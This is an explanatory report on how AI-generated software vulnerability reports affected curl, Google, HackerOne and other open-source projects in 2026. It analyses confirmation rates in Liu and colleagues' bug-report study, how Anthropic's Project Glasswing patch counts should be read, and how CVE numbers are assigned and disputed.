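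Some large companies were still receiving mostly bad reports. Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, said in May that submissions without real security impact were overwhelming his team. Many had no proof of concept or described something that GitHub's rules excluded.

Since 2022, Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program has paid for flaws in software that Google releases, such as the Go programming language. According to *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026), the programme's team began to demand stronger proof in March 2026 because many AI-generated reports had little security impact or gave made-up ways to trigger a flaw. On 1 October, the programme stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves. Google explained that automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic,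 *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

HackerOne, which runs the Internet Bug Bounty, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026 for a different reason. It said AI was helping people find flaws faster and across more software, which had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The programme had spent 80% of its rewards on discoveries and 20% on repairs. Several software companies fund it, and it covers widely used open-source software. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the programme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012.

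Google's suspension is evidence that AI reports are bad, at least the ones Google was getting. HackerOne's explanation for its suspension suggests that there were more findings than projects could repair, as one would expect if many of the reports were correct.

### A survey with conflicting answers

The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum about AI and vulnerability discovery on 30 July. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and hundreds answered questions about their experience. Almost half of the participants helped receive and check vulnerability reports.

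They agreed most strongly that the number of reports had grown, in some cases tenfold or more. Many said quality had dropped sharply because of false positives and long reports that ignored how the software was meant to work, but others said it had recently improved, particularly the proofs of concept and the writing. Most thought useful reports had become a smaller share of the total, while a few thought the share had grown.

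Several participants said that obvious slop was disappearing and that even incorrect reports now looked professional. The organisers concluded that "polished presentation no longer signals quality". According to Ding and colleagues, analysts relied on clear, well-organised writing to decide which reports to read first, because it used to be a sign that the writer had investigated carefully. In one study they cite, readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations were wrong.

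Both sides in the disagreement about quality could be right about the reports they receive. The organisers suggest that teams with stronger filters saw more useful reports than teams that took submissions from anyone. Filters can't fully explain the difference between curl and Google, however, since curl also accepts reports from strangers and says that slop has practically gone. Speakers at the forum described reports with fabricated evidence and references to nonexistent files and functions, so other people were still receiving the kind of report that fooled Stenberg in 2025.

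The survey can't show how common each experience was. The organisers treated it as a trial run, and their summary of the written answers uses words such as "many" and "a few" instead of counts.

### What caused the recovery at curl?

The end of payments, the platform changes and better AI models could each have improved the reports curl received, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

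If money was the main cause of the slop, the number of bad reports should have fallen after January and stayed low on any platform. Projects that never paid should have had little slop, and programmes that still pay should continue to get it. Stenberg had reason to suspect money, because curl's rewards ran from $500 for a LOW flaw to $10,000 for a CRITICAL one, and he thought this was why people labelled every report critical.

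If the platform was the main cause, bad reports should have declined during the month on GitHub and risen again after the move back to HackerOne.

If better models were the main cause, reports should have improved at many projects around the same time, whether or not those projects paid bounties. The number of good reports should also have risen, because more people would be able to find real flaws.

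The change of platform is the weakest explanation for the drop in AI slop, because reports returned in March without the slop. The move to GitHub could still explain why February was quiet, since some reporters may not have known where to send their reports.

Better models are a good explanation for the rise in good reports. The number of reports doubled after curl stopped paying for them, and other projects saw the same trend. Stenberg favours this explanation. When a reader asked what curl had changed, he replied, posting as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". This isn't literally true, since curl had just ended its bounty and switched reporting platforms twice, but he may have meant that the team did nothing new when it returned to HackerOne. He also told Elektroniktidningen that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the improvement, and that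 many of the other projects weren't on HackerOne.

Better models explain the disappearance of bad reports less fully. Slop made up about a fifth of the reports curl received in 2025. If people had kept sending as many slop reports while the total doubled, slop would still have been about a tenth of the total. Stenberg says slop has practically gone, so people must have stopped sending it or started using tools good enough that their reports were no longer slop.

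Google's experience suggests that money matters. Its reporters had access to the same improving models, but Google was still paying, and in October it was still receiving mostly invalid reports. Other differences between the two could also explain this. Google is a more famous target, has its own rules about what is valid, and was complaining specifically about automated submissions.

There is also evidence against the money explanation. At FOSDEM, an audience member said that security reports to a project with no bounty had risen by 600%, and asked how to stop them when there were no payments to end. Stenberg had noticed in 2025 that many people who sent slop believed they were helping.

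Better models seem to have brought most of the good reports, and ending payments may have helped deter some of the bad ones. How much ending payments helped is unknown, because report quality changed in about March, only weeks after the payments ended, and no comparable project was kept on the old terms.

Although Node.js' maintainers didn't choose to stop paying for reports, a before-and-after comparison of the project would again mix the loss of money with the improvement in models, because the payments stopped in the same spring. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the Internet Bug Bounty had funded the rewards since 2016, and that the money ended when that program paused. A convincing test would need several similar projects, with a random choice of which ones paid during the same months.

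### How well the filters worked

curl first tried asking. Its submission form required reporters to say whether they had used AI, and this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. The question would be of little use today even if everybody answered honestly, because nearly every report involves AI. Ding and colleagues make a similar objection to software that detects AI-written text: it can help to establish where a report came from, but not whether the report is correct.

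Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account. HackerOne's reputation scores fall when a project rejects a report, which deters experienced researchers with a record to protect, but a newcomer whose score falls can just open another account. Node.js now requires people who report vulnerabilities to have a minimum "Signal", a HackerOne score based on how their earlier reports fared. That removes the advantage of a new account, but it may also keep out a beginner who has found a real vulnerability. This could be a serious problem for a project like curl, where most reports come from people who have never reported anything to it before.

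By July 2025 Stenberg had published a list of 21 slop reports, with titles such as "Buffer overflow in strcpy". This public ridicule worked to some extent, but slop reports kept coming, perhaps because many of the people sending them were new to curl and had never seen the list. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, refundable if the report was sound, but thought this too hostile for an open project and difficult to administer.

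Requiring a reproducer is more promising because it tests the claim itself. It also takes an honest reporter less work than it used to. Stenberg says building one was once among the hardest parts of a report and now takes "a prompt or two". GitHub has required a working proof of concept since May. However, the fake HTTP/3 report came with a proof of concept, so the requirement helps only if somebody runs the code. Ideally, a machine would run it before any maintainer reads the report. Google's experience also suggests that people still send reports without proof when it is required.

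At the CVE Program's forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a check that takes less effort. Her team is developing MINT, a program that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then rates the report's quality and severity for a maintainer to review. The lookup would probably have exposed the HTTP/3 report in seconds, but it wouldn't catch a false claim about a real function.

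Duplicates and ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities now make up much of maintainers' work, and even a perfect test for fabrication would not remove them. Curl's July break was the only filter that removed those as well. Stenberg recalls one report that month, sent to his private email address, and he ignored it.

### Whose confirmation rate is it?

Each of these filters can change a project's confirmation rate even if people keep using the same AI models, and so can reporters' habits. Suppose a model examines a program and writes 100 reports, 20 of which describe real, previously unreported vulnerabilities.

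- If one person submits all 100, the project confirms 20, which is 20%.
- If a careful researcher checks them first, throws out 70 of the 80 false reports and mistakenly discards two real ones, the project confirms 18 out of 28, or 64%.
- If five people run the model, get the same 100 reports and submit everything, the project receives 500. It confirms the first copy of each real vulnerability and marks the others as duplicates, so the rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%.

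The model is equally accurate in all three cases. The third case is an extreme version of what Torvalds described, and it becomes more likely as a model becomes more popular. A widely used model could therefore have a lower confirmation rate than an equally accurate one that few people use.

A programme's confirmation rate also falls if good reporters leave, even though the remaining reports are no worse than before. Shubham Shah, a security researcher and co-founder of Assetnote, told Help Net Security that he no longer expected to send his best work to some programmes he had contributed to for a decade, because they treated him like someone with no record.

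For these reasons, curl's fall to 5% in 2025 is poor evidence of how accurate AI models were at the time, and its recovery in 2026 doesn't measure any particular model's improvement. Reporters rarely say which model they used. Some of the best results also came from specialists. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent over a year examining curl with their own AI tools, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Stenberg credits both the tools and the skilled people who checked the findings.

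The November scan is better evidence about a single AI system, because one company ran it and curl's maintainers judged all 45 vulnerabilities it reported. To compare that result with another system's, an evaluator would still need to know how many findings each company discarded before submission, whether people or software did the checking, and how the project counted duplicates.

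## How often AI reports are confirmed, rejected or left undecided

curl's maintainers gave a verdict on all 45 vulnerabilities in the November scan, which is unusual. When Liu and colleagues examined 396 reports of bugs that AI had discovered in other projects, they found no clear verdict on 62.37% of them. The confirmation rate for those reports is 26% if an evaluator counts the undecided ones and 68% if not. Anthropic's patch counts raise a similar problem. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings the company had reported, and the rest could be errors or could simply be waiting.

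### A study of 120,918 bug reports

Besides submitting 53 reports of their own, Liu and colleagues collected 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They began with the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of eight programming languages. They kept those with 500 to 4,000 entries in their public issue trackers over the period and at least one new entry in 2026. They then drew 100 at random from the remaining 376 and added the Linux kernel. The upper limit prevented a few huge projects from dominating the results, but it also excluded some that receive the most reports.

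The researchers sorted the reports by what people had written about AI in them and in the discussion that followed:

- In an AI-discovered report, AI was the first to identify the problem.
- In an AI-assisted report, a person ran into the problem and used AI to diagnose it, reproduce it or write it up.
- In a suspected report, a maintainer suspected that AI had written it, but nobody confirmed this.

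Together these "AI-involved" reports number 3,000, or 2.5% of the total. Their share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. All but 24 of the 396 AI-discovered reports date from 2026.

There were too many discussions for people to read, so a language model, GLM 5.3, labelled them. It followed written definitions and had to quote supporting text for labels that required explicit evidence. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then labelled everything again, and three people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. This procedure would miss a mistake that both models made, such as reading a maintainer's "thanks, we'll take a look" as a confirmation.

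The results apply only indirectly to vulnerability reports. Most of the reports are public bug reports, while people usually report vulnerabilities privately. "Valid" here means the maintainers agreed there was a bug, so the rates aren't comparable with curl's rate of 15% or 16%, which counts only vulnerabilities.

Many people also use AI without mentioning it, and their reports ended up in the "other" group. This probably makes the AI-involved reports and the rest look more alike than they are. Maintainers have more reason to voice a suspicion of AI use when a report is wrong, so the "suspected" label partly depends on the verdict.

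### More complete, but no more often valid

The table shows the verdicts as Liu and colleagues found them in late October 2026.

| Type of report | Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 396 | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 2,508 | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Suspected AI | 96 | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
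| Other | 117,918 | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Among decided reports, maintainers found 61.0% of those with AI involvement valid, against 51.3% of the others, but AI may not explain the difference. Python projects received almost half of the AI-involved reports but less than a quarter of all reports, and AI-involved reports are also more recent. If AI users mostly write to projects that confirm a lot of reports, their reports will be confirmed more often even if AI makes no difference.

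To deal with this, the researchers compared AI-involved reports only with other reports that the same project received in the same quarter. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to projects and quarters with more AI-involved reports. After this adjustment, the lead of almost ten percentage points became a difference of -0.37 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

However, the AI-involved reports were more complete. The researchers checked each report for seven elements, including steps to reproduce the problem and a description of what should have happened. They rated 50.7% of AI-involved reports as high quality, compared with 33.8% of the others, and a gap of 8.72 points remained after the same adjustment. High-quality reports had better odds of confirmation than medium-quality ones, but a detailed report can still describe a problem that doesn't exist, as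 the fake HTTP/3 report to curl did.

For AI-discovered reports alone, the confirmed share of all reports was 10.92 percentage points lower than for comparable reports, a statistically significant difference. Among decided reports, it was only 3.73 points lower, with an uncertainty range from 13.3 points lower to 6.3 points higher. The invalid share was not significantly higher either. AI-discovered bugs probably get fewer confirmations mainly because they get fewer verdicts.

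### Reports that nobody answered

Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of AI-discovered reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. They also counted the actions maintainers took in that time, such as running a test, reading the relevant code or proposing a fix. Maintainers took an average of 0.93 actions per AI-discovered report, compared with 2.18 per AI-assisted report and 2.00 per ordinary report.

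Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that closed within 90 days, 96 closed without a clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. An evaluator who counted every closed, unconfirmed report as a rejection would record failures that no maintainer had explained.

The researchers' explanation is that these reports often don't come from someone affected by the bug. About half of the AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, while 70% of the AI-assisted ones came from ordinary use of the software. Someone whose program crashed can say what they were doing and will probably keep asking for a fix. A report that a pointer might be null in some branch of the code gives the maintainer less reason to act, and there may be nobody to answer questions about it. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Maintainers may also skip reports because they can see that AI produced them.

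Missing verdicts also make the study's most encouraging result harder to interpret. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the share judged valid rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter, after adjustment for project and type of AI involvement. The share of reports left undecided also grew, from 43.15% of those from 2024 to 52.19% of those from January to September 2026. If busy maintainers increasingly answered only the most convincing reports, the share judged valid would rise without any improvement in the reports.

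A rough calculation suggests that the growth in undecided reports can't explain the whole rise in the confirmation rate. A rise of 4.89 points per quarter adds up to almost 50 points over the whole study. If maintainers confirmed 40% of the AI-involved reports they decided in 2024, and all of the growth in undecided reports since then came from bad reports they would once have rejected, that share would have risen to only about 48%. Some of the remaining rise is probably real improvement, although maintainers could also have changed which reports they answer in ways that wouldn't show up in the totals.

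Undecided reports grew partly because maintainers had less time to review the newest ones. The researchers took their last snapshot on 24 October, less than four weeks after the reports from the end of September came in. Validity still rose when the researchers left out the final quarter.

### Why maintainers rejected reports

About a quarter of the rejected AI-involved reports described behaviour that the maintainers intended, and 22.5% were out of scope, for example because the bug was in another project or an unsupported version. A report could be rejected for more than one reason. Incorrect technical claims were 4.62 percentage points more common in rejected reports with AI involvement than in other rejected reports, and problems that maintainers couldn't reproduce were 3.65 points more common. For AI-discovered reports, the difference in incorrect claims was 14.44 points.

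Liu and colleagues describe a convincing-looking report from January 2026, in which a scanning tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed ten security problems in Browser-use, a program that lets AI agents operate a web browser. One attack, which the report called "validated", depended on someone changing the address from which the program downloads templates. A project member replied that the address was a constant written into the code. Two months later, somebody used Claude to find a real bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. A check for missing keys was backwards on one type of processor. The maintainer apologised, promised a fix and added tests.

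An evaluator can't treat every "invalid" verdict in this study as an AI mistake. The study counts duplicates and already-fixed bugs as rejections, under "other reasons". Those reports may be accurate, and so may out-of-scope reports.

The study gives separate figures for the reproducers included in reports. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of those explicitly described as AI-generated, against 5.14% of all others. The sample contained only 34 AI-generated reproducers, eight of which were rejected. Within the same quarter, the odds of rejection were about eight times as high for the AI-generated ones, with a plausible range from 3 to 19, so it is fairly clear that they were rejected more often but uncertain by how much. People may also be more likely to mention that AI wrote a reproducer when it has failed.

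AI-assisted reports had 2.25 times the odds of being valid if AI had helped to reproduce or test the bug, which would raise a 50% chance to about 69%. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. The better odds are compatible with the high rejection rate for AI-generated reproducers, because a reproducer is good evidence only once somebody has run it successfully. Real bugs are also easier to reproduce, so the better odds don't show that asking for a reproducer makes a report correct.

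Even a confirmed report can be partly wrong. Maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes in reports they accepted as valid. The verdict alone therefore doesn't show whether an AI system understood the bug.

Maintainers have begun to use AI for this work too. AI bots, or people who acknowledged using AI, wrote 0.07% of maintainer replies in 2024 and 0.31% in 2025. The share averaged 3.40% from January to September 2026 and was 6.88% in August. Bots wrote about two-thirds of these replies, and five projects accounted for 63.6% of them in 2026, so most projects had seen few. More than half of the actions in the AI-involved replies were checks on whether a bug was real. If this trend continues, more "outside" verdicts will partly reflect another model's output, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that produced the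 report.

### The range of possible confirmation rates

An evaluator who doesn't know how the undecided reports would turn out can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. The lowest assumes that maintainers would reject all of them, and the highest that they would accept all of them:

- Lowest rate = accepted reports / all reports
- Highest rate = (accepted reports + undecided reports) / all reports

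Of the 53 reports that Liu and colleagues submitted themselves, maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and left 14 undecided. The acceptance rate among the 39 decided reports is 94.9%. The final rate for all 53 would be 69.8% if maintainers rejected all 14 undecided reports, 83% if they accepted half and 96.2% if they accepted all of them. Maintainers would have to accept about 13 of the 14 for the final rate to match 94.9%.

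There is little reason to expect undecided reports to resemble decided ones. Maintainers choose what to look at first, and a clear report of a serious crash in a well-maintained part of the program is easier to judge and more likely to be accepted. Reports of doubtful or trivial bugs can wait for months. Some projects answer almost every report and others almost none, so decided reports come disproportionately from responsive projects. The decided reports could therefore be unrepresentative even if every verdict is correct.

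The bias doesn't always favour the AI system. Maintainers can reject an obviously false report in a minute, while a subtle but correct one may need days of investigation. If they reject the obviously false reports first, the undecided reports will contain a higher share of real bugs than the decided ones. The two rejected reports were close decisions. One described a robustness problem that the maintainers didn't think worth fixing, and the other concerned failures that appeared only with sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer switched on.

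Of the 396 AI-discovered reports in the main study, maintainers confirmed 101 and rejected 48, and 247 were still undecided. The final confirmation rate could be anywhere from 25.5% to 87.9%, a range so wide that it is nearly useless.

The researchers compare their 69.81% confirmation rate with the 25.51% rate for all AI-discovered reports as evidence for their reporting method. They reran every reproducer on the latest version, had colleagues look for mistakes, and made a named person responsible for follow-up. These steps are sensible, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. All 53 of the researchers' bugs came from fuzzing, which feeds a program generated inputs until it fails, so every report began with an observed failure. Only 4.3% of the AI-discovered reports in the main study came from fuzzing. Much of the difference also comes from reports that never received a verdict,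 which made up 26% of the researchers' reports and 62% of the others.

An evaluator can narrow the range by waiting, or by paying an independent expert to judge a sample of the undecided reports. The sample has to be random, because otherwise the expert may also start with the easy reports.

### Patch counts in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software before attackers can. It began in April 2026 and includes scans of open-source projects. By 22 May, Anthropic had privately disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard, as quoted in a mailing-list message the next day. Of the patched flaws, 88 had a CVE number or a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice that a project publishes on GitHub.

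At that point maintainers had patched 6% of the findings. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The company also counted 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, but the sum of the two isn't the number of vulnerabilities, since one finding may have both.

While a programme is still sending out reports, we should expect a low share of the flaws to have been patched, even if every report is correct. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched and suspected something "fishy" in the data. Maintainers would presumably fix real flaws, but patches take time. Suppose that a company sends maintainers 100 correct reports on the first day of each month from January to June, and that each flaw takes five months to patch. On 2 June, the company has sent 600 reports and maintainers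 have patched only January's 100, or 17%.

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, and the company's policy allowed 90 days for a fix. Anthropic's count also left out some patches, because projects don't always announce security fixes and the company had to use Claude to look for them. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

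Anthropic also said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates how long maintainers take. If it covers only patched bugs, a bug that takes six months to fix doesn't count toward the average until those six months have passed.

The November figures show that the delays go well beyond 90 days. By then, every report from before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals, so the true share could be a little higher, but many early findings must still have been open. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the 90-day deadline without becoming public.

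False positives can't account for most of the unpatched findings unless they are far more common than any review has suggested. Outside firms rejected 5.8% of the findings they examined, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings went directly to maintainers without their review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. If a third of those 3,225 were false, which is several times the rate the firms found, about 4,000 real findings would remain, and the patched share would rise only from 12% to 16%.

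Delay is therefore the best explanation for most of the gap, but the published totals can't prove it. A maintainer might agree that a bug is real but decide never to fix it, or might reject the report without Anthropic disclosing it. The dashboard has no total for rejected reports, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 4,458 unpatched findings are waiting for a fix, declined or wrong. Schneier's complaint about withheld details is fair in this respect.

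Patches are also imperfect evidence of success. Anthropic counts a finding as patched if a fix appears after it sent the report, but somebody else may have reported the same flaw first. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 findings that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### What the critics count

A patch rate should be calculated from the number of reports sent, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the project's results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic had 37,966 findings and its public ledger marked only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. But most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic had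 never reported.

The numerator is also in dispute. The ledger lists 217 fixed findings, but the dashboard shows 629 patches. In September, Garrity found a similar mismatch, 202 against 421. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic reveals a finding's details in the ledger only after its disclosure window closes. Until the end of 2026, its policy is to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. Outsiders can't check the 629 figure until the two sources agree.

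VulnCheck also questions how the true positive rate could rise to 94.2% while the ledger listed about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. These figures are compatible because the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one, so not every withdrawn entry was an error.

A more serious problem with the 94.2% is that it covers so few of the candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November there were about 9,000 more candidates, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376 in total, confirming 6,009 and rejecting 367. Calculating the bounds as before, between 16% and 99% of all candidates are real. The true share is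 probably much closer to 99%, but the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, and the rate for the others may differ.

### Measuring patches by age

The best way to separate delay from error is to compare reports at the same age. An evaluator would take all reports that are at least 90 days old and calculate the share patched by day 90, then do the same for 180 days. This keeps new reports from lowering the rate. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they compared how quickly reports closed, excluding any they had observed for less than 90 days. If the patched share of an old group levels off well below 100%, maintainers have probably declined or abandoned the remaining reports.

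Comparisons with 2027 will need extra care because Anthropic is shortening its deadlines to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January. Like Tarreau of HAProxy, the company argues that a flaw is now unlikely to stay secret for long. Shorter deadlines may lead maintainers to patch sooner, which would raise the 90-day rate even if the findings were no better.

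Anthropic's reporting pace also affects the totals. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a sustainable pace before it sends one project a large number of findings. A slower pace would raise the patched share by giving maintainers time to catch up, and a sudden batch of reports would lower it.

Some of the missing evidence should soon be available. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to deal with the overdue high- and critical-severity reports, after which it plans to publish them. Outside experts will then be able to judge how many of the findings that went unpatched for months were real.

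## Who assigns CVE numbers and why the counts differ

By November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, but the company counted only 230 CVE records. This doesn't mean the other patches fixed trivial bugs. At the end of March 2026, 502 organisations could issue CVE numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They differ on which flaws need a number and how many flaws can share one, so a CVE count depends on where an AI system looks for flaws as well as how many it finds.

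Researchers were using CVE numbers as evidence long before AI systems found many flaws. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences and found that researchers who wanted to show results on real software had requested and received CVE numbers of questionable quality. A CVE number looks good in a paper because readers may take it for an outsider's endorsement, even if the outsider checked very little.

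Individual researchers also want CVE numbers. In early 2026 Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote that someone was disputing curl's refusal to issue one. Someone who works on the firmware updater fwupd replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV!"

### CNAs, Roots and CNAs of last resort

The CVE Program leaves most decisions to its CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each of which has an approved scope. A software company's scope is usually its own products, while a research firm's might be any flaw its staff discover in a product that no other CNA covers. The Record reported in 2025 that about 90% of the material in the CVE database came from voluntary contributors around the world.

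Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs and settle complaints about them. Red Hat, for example, hears appeals from people who believe a CNA under its supervision wrongly refused to issue a number. Roots report to Top-Level Roots, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and MITRE, which is also the programme's secretariat. A Council of Roots can make the final decision in a dispute, and the CVE Board approves the rules.

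Many open-source projects aren't CNAs and don't fall within another CNA's scope. A CNA of last resort can issue numbers for these projects. MITRE also has this role, and prefers requests to come from the software's supplier, which for an open-source project means its maintainers. If the supplier is unwilling to ask or doesn't answer, MITRE accepts a request from whoever found the flaw. That person has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. MITRE then checks, "to the extent practical", whether there is reasonable evidence for the claim.

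A CVE number from MITRE might therefore rest on a maintainer's confirmation or mostly on the finder's account, and an evaluator can't tell which from the number alone.

### What gets a number, and how many

Under CVE Program rules that took effect in August 2026, a flaw should count as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Flooding a server with traffic usually doesn't qualify. Neither does an attack that requires physical access to a device, unless the product is supposed to resist such attacks. An insecure default setting usually does. Most of these rules use the word "should", which the program defines as a recommendation, so two CNAs can treat the same flaw differently without breaking a rule.

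A CNA issues a separate number for each flaw that developers could fix independently. Suppose that Larkspur, the fictional image library, multiplies an image's width by its height and gets a result too large to store, so it reserves too little memory and writes past the end. The second error happens only because of the first, so the two get one number. A separate mistake in how Larkspur reads colours would get its own. If the CNA is unsure whether two flaws are independent, it should issue a single number.

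If 30 programs contain the same faulty code copied from Larkspur, they share one CVE number, but if their developers each made the same mistake in their own code, each program should get a separate number. An AI system that learns to recognise one common mistake could therefore be credited with 30 CVE numbers for what is arguably one insight.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, has the first claim to assign a number. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public:

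- For a public flaw, a Root decides whether it is a vulnerability. If so, the Root must have another CNA issue the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The same applies if the first CNA doesn't respond within 72 hours.
- For a private flaw that the first CNA doesn't consider a vulnerability, the person who wants the number has to start a dispute.
- For a private flaw that the first CNA accepts as a vulnerability but won't number, the person can ask a CNA of last resort without a dispute. If that person represents a CNA with a suitable scope, it can issue the number itself.

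According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) from 7 January, the 72-hour limit should start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the first report arrives. A CNA that is still examining a report could therefore take much longer than three days. People often misunderstand this, and the board acknowledged that ambiguous language had contributed to the confusion.

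A dispute starts with the CNA and can move up through the Roots. The original policy from the CVE Program (2022), since revised, gave a CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally another five to decide it. It also allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record with a "disputed" tag when people agreed that a bug existed but not that it was a vulnerability. An AI company could therefore truthfully cite a CVE number for a bug that the software's maintainers don't consider a vulnerability.

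### curl's dispute over a leading dot

On 8 December 2025, curl's maintainers fixed a bug in how the program checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A "wildcard" certificate can cover many names. One for `*.example.com` covers `shop.example.com` but shouldn't cover `.example.com`, which has nothing before the first dot. When curl used certain encryption libraries, it accepted the certificate for that name too.

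An attack would have required several other conditions. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* explains that the internet's naming system doesn't allow names that start with a dot, so the address would have had to come from somewhere else, such as an edited file on the user's computer. The user would then have had to request that name, or a malicious website would have had to redirect curl to it. The attacker would also have needed an impostor server with the right wildcard certificate.

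curl's maintainers fixed the bug and added tests for it, then decided that it was "lower than LOW" and didn't need a CVE number. The reporter disagreed and took the case to MITRE. The dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026, and the team explained its decision and linked to the public discussion. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and once more on 15 June. Both times, the team sent almost the same answer and the same link.

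On 24 June, MITRE upheld the refusal and called its decision final. The dispute had lasted 134 days, although curl's maintainers had fixed the bug two months before it began.

The decision only modestly supports the maintainers' judgment. In its letter, MITRE summarises their argument that the attack requires a privileged local attacker, and agrees with it, but adds no analysis of its own. MITRE could have disagreed, because the CVE Program's rules recommend that other CNAs accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists, but not a supplier's finding that one doesn't. The rules also advise a CNA that can't reach a clear decision to issue a number.

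The case is consistent with Stenberg's remark that someone else could issue the number if curl ignored a true vulnerability, because MITRE agreed that this bug was not one. MITRE confirms that it can issue a number within another CNA's scope after a valid dispute. It says this is common when a CNA issues numbers only for flaws above some level of risk, a policy it calls a "bug bar".

Another dispute, which the CVE Board discussed in January 2026, had the opposite outcome. One CNA had asked a supplier's CNA for a CVE number on behalf of a researcher, but the supplier's CNA did not at first consider the issue a vulnerability. The first CNA took the dispute to MITRE and then published the CVE record itself. The CVE Program didn't name either organisation or describe the flaw, so outsiders can't judge whether it was more serious than curl's.

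A supplier's reason for refusing a CVE number can also affect what the reporter has to do next. Under the August rules, a reporter who is told the issue is not a vulnerability must go through a dispute that could last months, but one who is told it is a vulnerability too small to number can go straight to a CNA of last resort. curl's maintainers use their NONE label for both kinds of issue.

If two AI companies have the same findings and only one appeals every refusal, that company will therefore probably get more CVE numbers.

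### Linux, Mozilla, GitHub and FFmpeg

The Linux kernel's developers assign CVE numbers freely. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might let an attacker compromise a computer, but that this often isn't apparent when someone fixes the bug. The team that assigns the numbers is therefore "overly cautious" and gives one to any bug fix it identifies as a potential security issue.

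The CVE Program recommends that CVE Numbering Authorities assign numbers to vulnerabilities rather than fixes, whether or not a fix exists. The Linux kernel team instead normally waits until a fix has reached a stable version of Linux, then ties the number to that change, although people can ask for a number earlier. The team leaves users to work out whether a flaw affects them, and warns that many of its CVEs won't be relevant to a given system.

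The Linux kernel's developers took over assigning its CVE numbers in 2024. Lusk, an independent security researcher, reports in *The Linux kernel wanted to be a CNA* that the kernel went from roughly a hundred CVEs a year to several thousand, and attributes much of the increase to a tool that scans fixes and generates the records automatically. The increase does not reflect a comparable drop in Linux's security. But the change would have made each kernel bug found by an AI system much more likely to get a CVE number.

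The kernel has separate procedures for judging security reports and assigning CVE numbers. In May 2026, its developers published a threat model that excludes, among other things, attacks using specially crafted filesystem images. An evaluator could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same flaw if the security team declined the report as an ordinary bug and the numbering team still gave the fix a CVE number.

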